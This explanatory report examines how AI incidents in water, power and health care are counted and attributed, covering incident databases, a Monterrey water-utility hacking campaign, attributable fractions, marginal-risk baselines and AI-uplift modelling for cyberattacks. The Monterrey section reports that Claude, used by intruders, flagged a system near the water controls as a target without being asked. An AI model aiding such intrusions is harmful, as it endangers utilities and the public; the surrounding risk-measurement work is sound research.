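Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors review submissions before publication. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They don't decide whether the allegations are true, and one adequate source is enough. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. If an AI system that doses chlorine detected its own error and shut down, editors would usually leave the event out, although a reliability engineer would want to count it. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that incident numbers reached 1618 at the end of July 2026, after 148 additions in three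 months.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a procedure that relies on language models instead of editors. A news service groups articles about the same happening into events. One model discards events that seem unrelated to AI harms, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, where harm occurred, or hazards, where it plausibly could have. The models then label the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label. Disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a harm, with no minimum size. By September 2026 the OECD listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards.

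The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository has the loosest test of AI's role. It accepts incidents and controversies "driven by and relating to AI", according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Anyone can submit an entry, and reviewers check it before publication. In May 2024 it held 905 entries and AIID held 657. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the two in September 2026 and found 2,872 distinct incidents since 2016, so AIAAIC probably holds more than a thousand that AIID lacks.

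The fourth is the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, it uses language models to classify 1,600 incidents from AIID by cause, type of risk and severity. It adds no events of its own, so an analyst who cites both the tracker and AIID is citing the same reports twice.

The tracker's severity scores are also a weak basis for a base rate. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the newest models agreed more closely than that with the ratings the reviewers settled on after discussion. The figures are rough because they cover only ten incidents, but a base rate needs a severity threshold, and the two reviewers often disagreed about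 how severe a harm was.

Counting the entries on water, power and health care takes extra work. AIM labels each entry with industries, but water shares a label with energy and raw materials. AIID has fields for developers, deployers, harmed parties and implicated systems, but none of these records the sector. Atherton sorted the 148 new incidents into ten themes, none of which is water, electricity or health care. Among the 123 titles from Incident 1471 to Incident 1593, none names a water or power utility, and only one concerns equipment used in treatment, a surgical navigation system that allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke. Atherton filed that incident under robotics and physical safety. The best starting point for a sector count is the merged collection that Allmendinger and colleagues released, because they gave each incident a field of use, with separate codes for health care,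 energy and the operation of critical infrastructure.

AIID's overall proportions are also a poor guide to utilities. MIT finds that about half of the incidents were intentional, but the most common purpose of the AI systems involved was making deepfake videos, so a water manager can't infer that half of AI failures at utilities will be attacks.

### One attack on a water utility, three entries

Between December 2025 and February 2026, hackers used commercial AI models in a campaign against Mexican public bodies, including Monterrey's water and drainage utility. They got into the utility's office computers but tried and failed to reach its operational technology. AIID has one entry for the campaign, and AIM has two.

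| Entry | Date | Event described | AI named | Place of the water utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, Incident 1430 | 1 December 2025 | Theft of 150 GB of government data | Claude | One of ten harmed parties |
| AIM, first entry | 25 February 2026 | Theft of 150 GB of government data | Claude and, at times, ChatGPT | Absent from the summary |
| AIM, second entry | 7 May 2026 | Attack on a water utility | Claude and OpenAI's GPT models | The target |

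The two databases date the campaign differently. According to the editor's note in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1430* (2026), 1 December is an approximation and the entry itself dates from 28 March 2026. AIM uses the date of the news. A yearly count would therefore put the campaign in 2025 in the AI Incident Database and in 2026 in AIM.

The two AIM entries are 71 days apart. AIM adds articles to an existing event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) is listed under the government and digital security industries, so a search for utilities would miss it. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) would appear in that search, labelled an incident rather than a hazard. That label is based on data theft, though, since the attackers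 never gained control of the water equipment. Depending on the database and the search, an analyst could find no AI attacks on water systems in this campaign, or one, or three by counting every entry.

Atherton and McGregor allow separate entries for a campaign and for one of its victims when each is useful by itself, provided that editors link them. But an analyst who adds up entries without checking the links will count the same harm twice.

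A database label also can't establish how much of an incident was due to AI. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* summarises an investigation by Dragos, an industrial security company. Claude identified a system close to the water controls as a potentially critical target without being told to look for one, but the models invented no new techniques for attacking control systems.

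The utility gave yet another account. In a press report kept by the AI Incident Database, its representative said that it had detected no intrusions or major vulnerabilities in the second half of 2025. That period includes only the first month of the campaign, December, so the statement may be true of the earlier months but wrong about December. A register that relied on the utility to report what it had noticed would have had no entry for December.

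### How reports can double while failures stay the same

Suppose a country has 400 serious infrastructure failures a year, and AI contributes to 100 of them. In the first year, journalists cover 20 of those 100 and ask about AI's role in 10 of them, so 10 enter a database. In the second year, both totals are the same, but journalists cover 25 of the 100 and ask about AI's role in 20, so 20 enter the database. The number of reports has doubled even though AI contributed to the same number of failures.

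| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Failures to which AI contributed | 100 | 100 |
| Share that journalists cover | 20% | 25% |
| Share of those in which someone asks about AI | 50% | 80% |
| Entries in the database | 10 | 20 |

A larger sample would make the analyst more confident of the wrong conclusion. With ten times as many failures, the entries would rise from 100 to 200, a change too large to attribute to chance.

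People are asking about AI more often. Allmendinger and colleagues studied the financial filings of 328 companies that had provided or used an AI system involved in an incident. The share whose filings named any harm from AI rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Only 6% of the new warnings followed an incident of the same type at the same company in the previous twelve months. The researchers conclude that companies were responding more to the release of ChatGPT than to their own failures. Utilities' investigators and local reporters may also have started asking about AI more often for the same reason, although the filings can't show that.

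Incident counts can rise because of more harm or more press attention, and the two are hard to separate. The consultancy RockCyber, citing Stanford University's AI Index, gives 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The OECD found that incidents in its own monitor had grown, but that their number per AI news event had stayed stable. The stable ratio makes a surge in harm less likely, but the volume of AI news is a poor measure of exposure, because a pumping station can run on AI for years without making the news.

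Incident counts can also be too low. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which uses counts from the AI Incident Database (AIID) to study insurance for AI, argues that media attention raises the count, but that journalists lose interest in failures once they become routine, which lowers it. It suggests that the missing reports probably outweigh the extra ones. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to correct for attention with Google search data, but people also search more when harm increases, so the correction may remove part of a real rise.

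Editors' choices matter as much as journalists' do. Atherton became interested in manipulated media around Kosovo's election and searched back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of frequency. If an editor searched a regional newspaper's reports on water utilities in the same way, the database would seem to show a wave of AI failures in water within a month. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, adds that AIID, AIAAIC and AIM all rely mainly on English-language sources and favour sudden, alarming events. In infrastructure, they would be more likely to record a hacked pump than a forecasting model that wastes a little fuel every day.

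Operators and AI companies have reasons to keep quiet about incidents. A utility, for example, may fear that publicity would help the next attacker. In their own securities filings, companies mentioned fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to them. The editors of the AI Incident Database describe its contents as representative of "public incidents", not of all incidents.

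Late reports make the newest counts too low. Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the database's date was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and for a quarter of them the gap was longer than 485 days. A count of 2026 incidents made in January 2027 will therefore keep rising for a year or more.

Definitions change as well. In November 2024 the OECD replaced its older machine-learning classifier with language models, and it has been relabelling earlier entries since. An analyst comparing 2023 with 2025 has to check that both years have been through the same procedure. Screening can also reduce the count substantially. AIM had 9,218 incidents in spring 2026, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Allmendinger and colleagues started from the longer September list and kept only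 6,129, after removing events without actual harm or a real AI role and merging duplicates with the other databases.

Single entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm among American users or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025 and estimated that these covered 10,014 to 110,025 conversations, mostly because a few entries were about whole groups of users. The OECD has a single entry, *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026), for the August warning about Siemens controllers, which did not include a number of victims.

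Mengesha and colleagues recommend specifying the subjects, their exposure, the event and the period before counting anything. A water regulator could ask how many community water systems with an internet-facing controller lose supply through an AI-assisted intrusion each year. The database entries then give a minimum count, and the analyst estimates the total and the exposure separately. If the plausible range for either spans more than a factor of 100, the researchers advise giving no estimate, which is probably the right choice today for AI-assisted intrusions at water systems.

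### Estimating the failures that nobody listed

Ecologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, on overlapping lists of patients. If one list has n1 events, another has n2, and m events are on both, the estimated total is

N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose a press database lists 60 AI-related intrusions at utilities in one year, and a regulator lists 40, of which 12 are also in the press database. The press database then includes 30% of the regulator's list. If it also includes 30% of all intrusions, the total is 60 / 0.3 = 200. The two lists together contain 88 different events, so 112 would be on neither. Because the overlap is so small, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 120 to 265.

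Capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between two lists, assumes that being on one list doesn't change an event's chance of being on the other. Two databases that draw on the same newspapers break this assumption. Suppose there were 200 intrusions, and utilities kept 150 of them secret. One database finds 40 of the 50 public cases, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both. The formula gives 40 × 30 / 24 = 50, which is the number of public cases and leaves out all 150 secret ones. The large overlap makes the estimate look precise, but the lists overlap so much because both miss the secret cases.

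AIID and the MIT tracker are the extreme case because every incident in the tracker comes from AIID. That makes m equal to n2, so the formula returns the size of AIID, which would imply that AIID had missed nothing.

Missed matches have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. If the analyst in the first example failed to recognise half of the shared events, m would fall from 12 to 6 and the estimate would double to 400. The Monterrey campaign shows how easily this happens. If both lists covered only 2026, AIM would include the campaign and AIID wouldn't, because of the date AIID's editors chose. Allmendinger and colleagues told their models to keep records separate when in doubt, since a wrong merger erases an incident. That is sensible for a catalogue, but it would raise a capture-recapture estimate.

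A third list helps, because analysts can then estimate some of the dependence between pairs of lists. But if all three lists depend on publicity, none of them includes events that operators kept secret. The better remedy is a list that doesn't depend on publicity, which in practice means mandatory reporting.

### What mandatory reporting would add

In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require operators to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Operators will report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but only once its final rule is in force. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026.

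The proposed CIRCIA rule covers hospitals with at least 100 beds and water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, which would exempt most of the 50,000 community water systems. It asks victims to describe the attackers' methods and the weaknesses they exploited, but it has no separate question about AI. Victims often couldn't answer one anyway, because a utility can see that someone ran a script on its network but usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. In the Mexican case, the evidence of AI's role came from the security company Gambit Security, and the utility had reported no intrusion. The rule could therefore give a much better count of attacks without showing how many involved AI.

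Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident once they have established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. They generally have up to 15 days to report, or two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure, and must then investigate. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These reports would record AI's causal role, although the company that sold the system would be the first to judge it.

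For infrastructure, the EU AI Act counts only a "serious and irreversible" disruption, so a blackout that ends when operators restore the power may not qualify. Medical devices have their own EU reporting rules, so for these devices Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and a death caused by a faulty diagnostic device would go to a different register. Article 73 also excludes attacks in which criminals use a general chatbot, as in Monterrey, because the chatbot is not a high-risk system run by the utility.

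The Act set Article 73 to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define high-risk systems, to as late as 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for medical devices. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it would cover few systems until those definitions take effect. Under the proposed timetable, suppliers of AI to water and power utilities might not have to report incidents before December 2027.

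Other rules are narrower. Mengesha and colleagues note that California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few developers of the most advanced models, and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. As of May 2026, they knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents.

Secrecy would limit outside researchers' use of these reports. Article 73 reports go to national authorities, which don't have to publish or combine them, and CISA is to publish only anonymous, aggregated findings from its reports. Without names, outside researchers can't tell which events also appear in the press databases, so they can't calculate m. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) starts its framework with the policy goal of a reporting system. If that goal is to measure how often AI causes failures,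 the agencies would need to match the events themselves and publish the size of the overlap.

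## Deciding how much of a failure is due to AI

The phrase "due to AI" can mean that someone was using AI at the time of a failure, that AI was part of the cause, or that there would have been fewer failures without it. These meanings can give very different counts, so even a complete register, with a full investigation of every entry, would not settle how many failures were due to AI.

Suppose a region has 1,000 water and power sites, and 100 of them would have a serious failure in a given year without AI. AI monitoring software prevents 30 of these failures. But AI causes failures at 40 other sites, 25 because intruders used AI-written scripts and 15 because an AI controller made a mistake. The total with AI is 100 − 30 + 40 = 110 failures. At 88 of these 110 sites, the staff or an intruder was using AI for something, even if only for drafting letters. Assume for now that AI played no part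 in the 70 failures that would have happened anyway.

| Question | Failures | Share of the 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Was anyone using AI? | 88 | 80% |
| Was AI part of the cause? | 40 | 36% |
| How far does the total exceed what it would have been without AI? | 10 | 9% |

The 36% is the etiologic fraction and the 9% is the excess fraction. The usual formula for the excess fraction is

excess fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

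where RR, the relative risk, is the failure rate with AI divided by the rate without it. Here RR is 110/100 = 1.1, and 0.1/1.1 is 9%.

Which share matters depends on the decision. The owner of one of the 40 sites has a complaint even though AI saved 30 other sites. A regulator deciding whether to allow AI in the region needs the net figure, measured in harm as well as in number of failures. If the 40 failures each caused the loss of 1,000 customer-hours and the 30 prevented ones would each have caused the loss of 2,000, AI adds ten failures but still saves the region 20,000 customer-hours. The 80% figure is the easiest of the three to collect, but it doesn't help anyone make a decision.

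Press databases can't supply the net figure. Even with perfect coverage, the AI Incident Database would list roughly the 40 failures AI caused and none of the 30 it prevented, because newspapers don't report a main that didn't burst.

### Harm that AI brings forward

In the region, the excess fraction is low because AI also prevents failures. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, showed that the fraction can be just as misleading for a cause that never prevents anything. They imagined a group of former soldiers exposed to radiation by a nuclear test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia; without the test, 18 would have. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 25%.

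At least two explanations fit those numbers. The radiation may have caused six of the leukaemia cases and played no part in the other 18, which makes the etiologic fraction 25%. Or it may have made all 24 cases appear five years early. Then it was part of the cause of every case, the etiologic fraction is 100%, and the six extra cases are ones that would otherwise have appeared after the 20 years were up. The records would be the same either way. Studying ten times as many soldiers wouldn't help, because only knowledge of how radiation causes leukaemia can show which explanation is right.

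Another of their examples applies to machinery almost unchanged. Suppose old pumps fail at a steady rate of one per pump every ten years, and an AI scheduler runs them harder and halves the life of every pump. AI is part of the cause of every failure. The yearly rate doubles, so the formula gives 50% if RR is a ratio of yearly rates. But over ten years 86% of the pumps fail instead of 63%, and if RR is a ratio of those proportions, the formula gives 27%. Over 50 years nearly all the pumps would have failed anyway, and the excess fraction drops below 1%. An analyst who reports a share "due to AI" therefore has to say whether it is based on rates or proportions, and over what period.

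The etiologic fraction has the opposite weakness. Greenland and Robins describe a soldier whom a machine gun kills ten seconds before a shell lands in his trench. The gun caused his death, and the fraction would count it the same if he had otherwise lived another 70 years. Where timing matters, they recommend measuring the time lost directly. Each pump lost five years of service, which an engineer can estimate from a good comparison group without knowing why the pumps wore out.

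For attacks, the time gained can decide whether there is a failure at all. Suppose intruders use AI to find a weakness in a utility's controller in March, and without AI they would have found it in September. If the utility would have left the weakness open, AI has made one outage happen six months earlier, and the year's count stays the same. If the utility was going to replace the controller in June, AI has added an outage.

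### The probability of necessity

An investigator explaining a single failure wants to know how likely it is that the failure would not have happened without AI. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, call this the probability of necessity (PN), which is the probability that an event would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both occurred.

Nobody can observe the same site with and without AI in the same year, so failure rates alone don't fix PN. They do limit it. Write p₁ for the share of sites that fail with AI and p₀ for the share that fail without it, and assume that the comparison between them is fair. Then

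(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

with zero as the lower limit if AI reduces failures. The expression on the left is the excess fraction, so the excess fraction is the least that PN can be.

If we treat the whole region as exposed to AI, p₁ is 0.11 and p₀ is 0.10, which puts the share of failures due to AI between 9% and 100%. The range is wide because the same two totals could have come about in very different ways. AI may have caused ten failures and prevented none, or it may have prevented all 100 of the old failures and caused 110 new ones. We set up the example so that the true share is 40 out of 110, or 36%, but it can't be determined by counting failures, however many we count.

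Knowing how the systems work narrows the range. AI must have caused ten more failures than it prevented. If engineers can show from the alarm logs that the monitoring software can't have prevented more than 30, then AI caused at most 40, and PN is between 9% and 36%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops a general version of this approach, which uses partial knowledge of the causal structure to rule out some possible histories. If AI prevented nothing, PN equals the excess fraction. That assumption is sensible for a tool that only writes attack scripts, but not for AI as a whole.

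Courts have often treated a doubling of risk as the test of legal responsibility, because a relative risk above 2 puts PN above 50%, or "more probable than not". Tian and Pearl point out that this is conservative, since PN can exceed 50% when the relative risk is well below 2. They also report Freedman and Stark's objection that group data can't prove what happened in a particular case, because such data ignore everything specific to the person suing. Tian and Pearl reply that if one took every detail into account, PN would always be zero or one, and nobody could estimate it. They think the law requires using the most specific features on which reliable data exist. A town whose pumps have stopped must also decide how much detail to use, as it did when choosing its reference class.

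All of this depends on a fair comparison, but utilities don't adopt AI at random. Suppose half the sites adopt it, mostly large and well-staffed ones, and 11% of the adopters fail, against 12% of the others. AI appears to reduce failures. But if only 10% of the adopters would have failed without AI, it raised their failures by a tenth. Tian and Pearl give a correction for this, which here changes the excess fraction from −9% to the true 9%. It requires an estimate of how many adopters would have failed without AI, which isn't in any register.

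### When removing AI changes nothing

The question behind PN is whether the harm would have happened without the cause. Lawyers call this the but-for test. It gives an absurd answer when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose an intruder uses an AI-written script to shut down a pumping station at two in the morning, and an hour later the only main leading out of it bursts from corrosion. Either event alone would have left the town without water at breakfast, so by the but-for test neither caused the breakfast outage. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

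Williams and colleagues describe a version with several companies. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill without its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions drop the but-for test in such cases and hold every company liable. Williams and colleagues suggest, without offering a full legal analysis, that courts could treat AI developers the same way when several models contribute to one harm.

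Overdetermined failures count toward the etiologic fraction but not the excess fraction, so an analyst who reports only one number has to say which fraction it is.

### When several causes are all needed

The opposite case is more common in infrastructure. Suppose all 25 of the region's extra intrusions needed both an AI-written script, to show the intruders how to proceed, and a factory password that the utility had never changed. Removing either one would have prevented all 25, so each accounts for 100% of them and the shares add up to 200%.

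That sum is correct, because each share is the fraction of failures that would disappear if someone removed that cause, and removing either cause can prevent the same failure. Greenland and Robins make the same point about lung cancer in people who both smoked and worked with asbestos, where the two shares add up to more than one. The shares should not be treated as parts of a whole, however. If the AI's developer and the utilities each paid for their full share, the victims would receive twice their losses.

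Greenland and Robins propose separating the cases that require only one of the causes from those that require both, and then deciding who pays for the joint cases. A court might assign 40% of the 25 intrusions, or ten, to the developer and the other 15 to the utilities. The 40% is a legal judgement about responsibility that no study of the intrusions could determine. The overlapping lapses at Walkerton pose the same problem.

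The share due to AI also depends on what everyone else does. Greenland and Robins compare causes like this to the gene for phenylketonuria, which leads to severe intellectual disability only in people whose diet contains enough of one amino acid. In a population where everyone avoids that amino acid, the share of disability due to the gene approaches zero. If the region's utilities changed their passwords and everything else, including the AI, stayed the same, the 25 intrusions would not happen and 85 sites would fail. That is 15 fewer than in the world without AI, so the excess fraction would fall from 9% to below zero. An estimate of AI's share based on badly secured utilities is therefore a poor guide to its share at well-secured ones.

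### Attackers who switch method

The example has so far assumed that AI had no part in the 70 failures that would have happened anyway. Now suppose that 20 of them were intrusions by skilled people who used AI-written scripts to save time but would have got in with older tools. AI was part of how these failures happened, so the etiologic fraction rises from 40 to 60 out of 110, or 55%, while the excess fraction is still 9%.

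This is displacement, in which the attacker changes method and the victim suffers the same harm. It makes counts of AI-assisted attacks a bad measure of what AI has added. Taking AI away from every attacker would prevent only 25 of the region's 45 intrusions with AI-written scripts. A rising share of attacks that involve AI may mean only that attackers have changed tools. The total number of attacks, their success rate and the damage they do are better measures.

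Displacement also occurs between targets. If ten of the 25 intrusions came from gangs that would otherwise have attacked factories, AI has shifted those ten attacks onto water and power without adding them to the country's total. A water regulator would be right to count them, while a national cybersecurity agency concerned with the total would be right to leave them out.

If AI is restricted, skilled attackers will switch to other tools, while novices may give up. Restrictions should therefore prevent a larger share of attacks by people who could not have managed without AI. Estimating how many attackers are in that group matters more than counting attacks that show signs of AI use.

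### Which world without AI?

Every figure so far compares the region with a world without AI. Developers and regulators also use other baselines, and each gives a different number of failures due to AI. Suppose the region would have 104 failures with last year's models, and 109 with rivals' current models but without one company's newest release.

| Baseline | Failures in that world | Failures added |
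|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | 100 | 10 |
| Attackers have only the internet; operators keep their AI | 85 | 25 |
| Everyone has last year's models | 104 | 6 |
| Everyone has rivals' current models, but not the newest release | 109 | 1 |

The internet baseline gives the largest figure because it assumes that attackers lose AI while defenders keep it. Human-uplift studies use a similar baseline, comparing people who have a model with people who have only a search engine. Their results also depend on whom the researchers recruit, since an expert with a search engine is already dangerous. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* notes that companies' thresholds often don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert.

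The dispute is mainly about using last year's models and rivals' models as the baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) accepts that comparing a new model with other available models can be useful, but argues that this must never be the only comparison, because the baseline rises with each release (the boiling frog problem). Raman and colleagues are most worried about models with open weights. A company can cut off access to a closed model within hours, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A dangerous open release therefore stays in the baseline permanently and makes the next one look harmless. Raman and colleagues call judging an open release against the previous one a slippery slope and bad risk management.

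Developers who use the rival baseline reply that a company can prevent only the harm that its own model adds. If the newest model adds one failure to 109, withholding it prevents that one failure, but the other nine that AI has added will happen anyway. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* applies this reasoning to testing by recommending the most intensive evaluation for open models that exceed the best closed ones and lighter measures for those well below them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also says fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if their competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

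The reply is arithmetically correct, but it assumes that attackers would switch to the rival's model without loss. According to Williams and colleagues, this requires that attackers know the rival's model is equally dangerous, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. If one in five of the 25 intruders used the best-known model and would give up rather than look for another, restricting that model would prevent five failures instead of one.

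The reply is even weaker for accidents, because nobody is looking for another way to cause one. If a company withdraws an unreliable AI controller and the utilities go back to their old automation, the controller's mistakes stop, whatever rivals are selling. Williams and colleagues therefore expect harm from accidents to grow with the number of people and systems that use risky models.

The argument that others are just as careless also loses most of its force when the total risk is low. *marginal risk is bs* gives the hypothetical example of a virus laboratory with poor security and a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If ten such laboratories already exist and the risks are independent, the chance of a pandemic in a given month is 9.6%. An eleventh raises it by 0.9 percentage points, almost the full 1% risk it poses alone. An additional source adds little only when disaster is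 already almost certain.

Most of the disagreement goes away if the baseline is the world that would exist if the decision went the other way. A company deciding whether to release one model should compare it with a world that has its rivals' models. A legislature can restrict every model at once, so it should compare with a world in which attackers have none of them, and the difference is then 25 failures instead of one. If it used the company's baseline, it would conclude each time that acting would achieve almost nothing. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

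### What developers have chosen

Williams and colleagues collected the relevant clauses from six companies' safety frameworks, which set out how the companies will handle severe risks. The table shows the versions in force in October 2025.

| Company | Baseline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A rival that has reached, or is about to reach, the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, while pressing the US government to regulate |
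| OpenAI | A rival's release of a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its safeguards if overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully; must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | Similar public models with weaker security | May adjust its recommended security levels |
| Meta | The same threat scenario without this particular model | Its critical threshold applies only if the scenario would not otherwise occur |
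| Microsoft | Existing tools and information, including open-weight models | Affects the model's risk rating |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Its thresholds concern "material uplift" beyond these |

Meta's rule applies a but-for test to a single model, and it fails for the same reason the test fails in the asbestos example. If Meta and another company released equally capable models on the same day, and either model would be enough for an attack, the attack would still occur without Meta's model, so Meta's model would not reach the threshold. The rule works only for the first model to make an attack possible.

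Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules are more careful, but they require a company to judge a rival's model and safeguards from outside. Companies find it hard to judge even their own. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. OpenAI must remain more protective than the rival, which at least prevents it from matching the weakest safeguards on the market, though a rival could then use the same rule to lower its own safeguards a little further.

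Outsiders can't easily tell which way the policies are moving. Stelling and colleagues read Google DeepMind's September 2025 version as the first to let risk relative to competitors justify a release. Williams and colleagues find the idea already in the February version, in a line the company then removed. Anthropic later published a third version of its policy, which dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining the change at length.

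A moving baseline would matter less if companies also set a fixed ceiling on total risk. A grid operator that allowed itself one more hour of outages each year than its neighbour, for example, would have no fixed limit on outages. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and none reached 25% on defining a tolerable level of risk in terms that outsiders could check. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that most mature safety-critical industries instead set acceptance criteria in advance and use a stable baseline.

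### Why recent "non-AI" data are no longer free of AI

A regulator who chooses a world without AI as the baseline still has to estimate what would have happened in it, and this has become harder every year since about 2023. Attackers use language models to write scripts and messages, and defenders use AI to search logs for intruders. Both uses change the number of attacks that investigators record as conventional.

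Suppose that, besides the 45 intrusions with AI-written scripts, the region had five with no AI at all, for a total of 50. Without AI there would have been 25, the five plus the 20 by skilled intruders who would have got in anyway. AI therefore doubled the number, and the excess fraction is 50%. But investigators recognise AI in only 15 of the 45, so they record the other 35 of the 50 intrusions as conventional. An analyst who uses those 35 as the baseline calculates an excess fraction of 15/50, or 30%, and may add that conventional attacks are rising for unknown reasons.

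AI used by defenders causes the opposite error. If ten of the 30 failures that monitoring software prevented would have been intrusions, the number without AI would have been 35, not 25. The analyst's baseline would then be right, but only because two mistakes cancelled out. In other cases they might not cancel, and the records would not show which mistake was larger.

Better detection of AI doesn't necessarily solve this, because the way analysts apply the label can create a pattern by itself. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Outcome-Triggered Treatment Timing and Spurious Event-Study Dynamics*, found this problem in an earlier study of scientists' output. The study had dated each scientist's adoption of language models to the first month in which a detector flagged at least one of their abstracts. A scientist who submits many papers in a month has more chances of a flag, so the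 apparent month of adoption tends to be a busy one. Output can then seem to rise after adoption even if the flags have nothing to do with AI.

A utility that dates "the start of AI attacks" to its first flagged script would make the same mistake. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of ordinary scripts, and each intrusion yields one script. A month with two intrusions has about a 10% chance of a false flag, and a month with 20 has a 64% chance. AI attacks would seem to begin during a wave of intrusions even if no attacker had used AI. Analysts can avoid this by taking the starting date from outside the utility's own records, such as the release date of a capable model.

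Records from before 2023 avoid nearly all of the contamination from language models, but they describe older equipment and different attackers. An analyst can still use the newer data to set limits. In the region, at least 15 of the 50 intrusions involved AI, if the recognition is reliable, and at most all 50 did. If the estimate from the earlier record, adjusted for the growing number of controllers on the internet, is 20 to 40 intrusions a year without AI, then AI's net addition is 10 to 30. That range is wide, but it doesn't depend on guessing who wrote a particular script.

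## Estimating how much AI helps attackers

Counts of past intrusions can put limits on estimates of how much AI has helped attackers so far, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs an estimate before many attackers have used it. In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published two papers on making such estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, two of them on electric utilities.

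### Four factors multiplied together

SaferAI's formula for the harm from one kind of attack is

yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose ten criminal groups each attack utilities twice a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $10 million. That makes 20 attempts, one success and $10 million of harm a year. If AI draws in five more groups, lets each group make three attempts instead of two, and raises the success rate to 7.5%, there are 45 attempts, about 3.4 successes and about $34 million of harm a year. Each factor rose by half, but together they more than tripled the harm. An analyst who considered only the success rate would have predicted $15 million.

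Murray and colleagues split the probability of success into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 goals. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the chances are multiplied. In the example, three steps with chances of 50%, 40% and 25% would give the 5%. Raising them to 57%, 46% and 29% gives 7.6%, so modest improvements at every step increase the overall chance by about half. Help could matter most at the least likely step, because raising the 25% to 100% would quadruple the success rate, while raising the 50% to 100% would only double it.

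The researchers connect the steps and the other factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which uncertain quantities depend on which others. A computer picks a random value for each quantity from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. This procedure, called a Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible yearly losses.

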